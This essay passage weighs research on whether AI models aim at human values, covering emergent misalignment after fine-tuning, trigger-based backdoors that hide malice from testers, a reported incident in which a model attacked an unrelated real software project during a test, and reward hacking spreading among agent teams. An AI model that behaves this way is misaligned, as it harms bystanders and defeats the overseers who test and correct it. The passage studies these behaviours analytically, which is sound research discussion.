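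This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's suggestion that human values are too "reflective" for an AI to represent naturally, at least for AI that learns from human writing. But a theory of morality is mainly about what people call right and wrong. Wentworth calls this goodness and distinguishes it from what a person wants. The emphasis models place on different moral concepts also seems to vary with the language they reason in. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that the role of care stays fairly constant across languages, while loyalty, authority and sanctity vary more.

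It is also hard to be sure what these directions represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure does not settle what a representation is about, and raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A frog snaps at flies, but also at small black pellets thrown past it, so its brain state might mean "fly" or "fly or pellet". Similarly, a direction that researchers label "care" might track suffering or just sad writing, and the two would differ only in unusual cases. Good answers don't settle this either. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can behave consistently without a coherent representation behind its behaviour.

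### From insecure code to general malice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions. The same kind of training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. The effect therefore came from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it, rather than from the code itself.

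Later work produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal states during good and bad answers and found a direction that separated them. Removing this direction from other models trained on different bad advice greatly reduced their bad answers too.

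A follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), examines why a model trained only on bad medical advice becomes bad in general. The model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine if the training also penalises it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without that penalty, it learns to be bad in general, a solution that fits the examples more efficiently and holds up better under small disturbances.

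Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI broke models' internal states down into many simpler features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Several of the features that changed most were linked to characters. The most important, which they called "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it improved a misaligned one. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model.

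These results might suggest a divide between aligned and unaligned computation. If a model stored each part of good conduct separately, learning to write insecure code would not affect its views on slavery. It does affect them, which suggests that secure code, honesty and kindness all depend on something they have in common. Models might then tend to be good in most ways or bad in most ways, and training that got much of goodness right might produce the rest too. That would give engineers some room for error. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI, wrote in February 2025 that Betley's result was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, for roughly this reason.

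### How general the shared direction is

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that there is no single direction for misalignment. In one family of models, the directions from training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%, which should not happen if the same internal change had made both models misaligned.

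Li and colleagues also found that, after harmful training, a model's answers tended to be less malicious the further a question was from the harmful examples. They measured this distance for 822 questions in the original model's internal space. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, but they calculated it from groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions. Rewriting the same content in another form, such as bad medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

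Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found more in common among misaligned models. They trained three copies of one small model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how far each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three copies. They also replaced each copy's top five heads with the original model's versions, and compared the effect with that of replacing other heads chosen at random.

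| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The effect is large, but it comes from only nine questions. It also fits Li and colleagues' results, because all three copies learned from bad advice and none from bad code. The copies started as the same model, so it isn't very surprising that training changed them in similar places. The kind of divide Wentworth had in mind should also appear in systems with different origins.

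### Why a villain is a weaker finding

Fiction and news reports contain many villains, and a model that predicts text has to learn how they talk. Harmful training might mainly raise the probability the model assigns to the assistant being a villain. Suppose this probability starts at one in a thousand, and each example of insecure code is 1.1 times as likely to come from a villain as from an honest assistant. After 73 examples, a villain is the more likely author, because 1.1⁷³ is slightly more than 1,000. If the user wanted the code for a class, both characters would write it, so the examples would not be evidence either way. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how thousands of examples could have a large effect even if each is only weak evidence.

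Li and colleagues doubt the persona account too. When they simply instructed models to be evil, the malice did not consistently fade as prompts became less similar to the harmful examples. They infer that emergent misalignment does not come from a model switching to a generally evil character. But a model that has only partly adopted a character might also show it most on prompts similar to those examples, so this evidence doesn't seem decisive.

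If the persona account is right, the direction separates heroes from villains as human writing portrays them, not systems aimed at human values from all others. The care system that closed Ruth's door could have been polite, honest about its reasons and scrupulous about her medicine, and it would probably have scored well on any test for malice. The same is true of a machine that values "schmonesty", or one that always keeps the savings account full. The direction would group most of the near misses that worry people with the heroes.

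Misalignment in these models also comes in degrees. Betley's model gave ordinary answers most of the time, and researchers can push a model along the direction by any amount. When Haseeb and Tahir pushed their medical model further, its misaligned answers rose from 12 in 20 to 17 in 20.

Bostock argues in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* that models have no superintelligent version of their character to learn from. If this is right, even a perfectly reliable hero persona would offer limited reassurance, because further training might turn both the hero and the villain into something that the old direction doesn't describe.

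### Whether a model has one set of preferences

Premise 3 supposes that a system's optimisation has a target. The best-known evidence that language models have something like one is in *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving a life, then looked for a single set of scores that would explain each model's choices. Larger models' choices fitted such scores better and contained fewer cycles like Francene's preferences about cities. Pairwise choices among three outcomes can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so random answers would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. Some of the scores were alarming. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value lives in some countries well above lives in others.

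In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned this kind of evidence. They found that the cultural values models express can change with details of presentation that should not matter. They also criticised forced choices between two options, because they offer no option for treating two lives as equal. When they let GPT-4o give a neutral answer, much of its apparent favouritism disappeared.

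Their criticism resembles the objection that human preferences are constructed. If a model's choices depend on how the question is posed, as the gamblers' choices did, there may be no single set of priorities behind them. Averaging results over both orders of the options can hide this problem, because a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent between any two outcomes.

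Coherent choices also don't prove that a system cares about what it is choosing between. A program that always chooses the shorter sentence never produces a cycle, but it doesn't care about anything the sentences describe. The large models were clearly doing something more intelligent, but a novelist can also give coherent answers on behalf of a character. And a questionnaire doesn't show whether the answers influence what a model does when it has a task to finish.

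### Knowing what is harmful and acting on it

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky described the real problem of building a friendly AI as communication, because no set of examples could fully define the boundary of a concept like "good". Language models have since made this problem look less hopeless. Many alignment researchers have long thought instead that a capable AI would of course know what people want, and that the difficulty is making it care. The two views are compatible because training can target a concept only if the model has already formed it. It therefore matters whether a model understands goodness while developers can still shape its goals.

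A system can have a concept of something without optimising for it. A satnav set to find the fastest route may have a label for every scenic road, but adding the label to another road won't change its route. We can test whether a system optimises for something by changing its beliefs about that thing and seeing whether it acts differently. Yu and colleagues' experiments don't quite do this. They altered a model's internal state, and its questionnaire answers changed. This shows that the concept of care affects the model's answers, but not that the model tries to bring about more care.

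During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that had nothing to do with the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, says no harm resulted. The institute replayed the situation with variations and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When asked separately, the model often judged that such an attack would be harmful, but telling it during the task that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

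The simplest reading is that the model, like the satnav, could recognise the harm but this did not change what it did. It may instead have disbelieved what it was told, because models often suspect that they are being tested. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attacks in 40% of runs when it thinks the target is fictional and never when it thinks the target is real. If it believes a warning that the target is real in only one run in twenty, the attack rate falls from 40% to 38%. Researchers would then need nearly 5,000 runs with the warning and as many without it for the gap to be twice its standard error. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from caring more about the target and how much from suspecting a test more often.

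Neither reading supports premise 3 much. If the model ignored the harm, its judgement and its conduct aimed at different things. If it disbelieved the warning, we still don't know what it was trying to achieve, because the test never changed its beliefs.

### Conduct that depends on company

Other agents can also change what a model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) describes 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The experiments used six leading models and about 20,000 agents (copies of a model working on tasks). Some agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94% of them cheated after they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it, and they went on to cheat at new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated,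 compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid also tried rejecting the teammate's cheat, but this did little to stop the agents from cheating. The result is evidence against one possible defence of premise 3, that the agents aimed throughout to do whatever their team accepts. On that view, they behaved well alone because they assumed that cheating was unacceptable, and changed when they learned otherwise. But then the rejection should have warned them against cheating. They seem instead to have copied what they saw, or to have taken the cheat as a sign of what sort of task this was.

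We could still describe the agents with one rule, such as "cheat if a teammate has cheated", just as one rule described the rats that wanted salt only when they lacked it. The rats' rule helps meet a bodily need, but it is hard to see what purpose the agents' rule serves. A rule can predict a system's behaviour very well without describing anything the system is trying to achieve.

Betley and colleagues found a similar dependence on context. They trained one model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers to other questions almost only when the trigger was present, so it would have seemed aligned to anyone who tested it without the trigger.

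Wentworth's divide could accommodate systems like these in two ways. The first is to count a system as aimed at human values only if it is aimed at them in every setting. This keeps the line sharp but probably puts every current model on the wrong side, including many that are useful and mostly honest. The second is to classify a system separately on each occasion, so that an agent could move to the wrong side when a new teammate arrives. The line might still be sharp on each occasion, but knowing which side a system was on before would give much less assurance about which side it will be on next.

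People are inconsistent in similar ways. Students who would never cheat alone may do so when everyone around them does. We usually say that they gave in to pressure, not that they have no values, partly because many feel ashamed later and some try to put it right. Vaid's agents might also call cheating wrong if somebody asked them separately, as the model in the institute's test often did with its attack. We would then have to ask whether their cheating was a lapse from their values or better evidence of those values than anything they say, which is the same kind of question as whether the dieter's slice of cake was a mistake.
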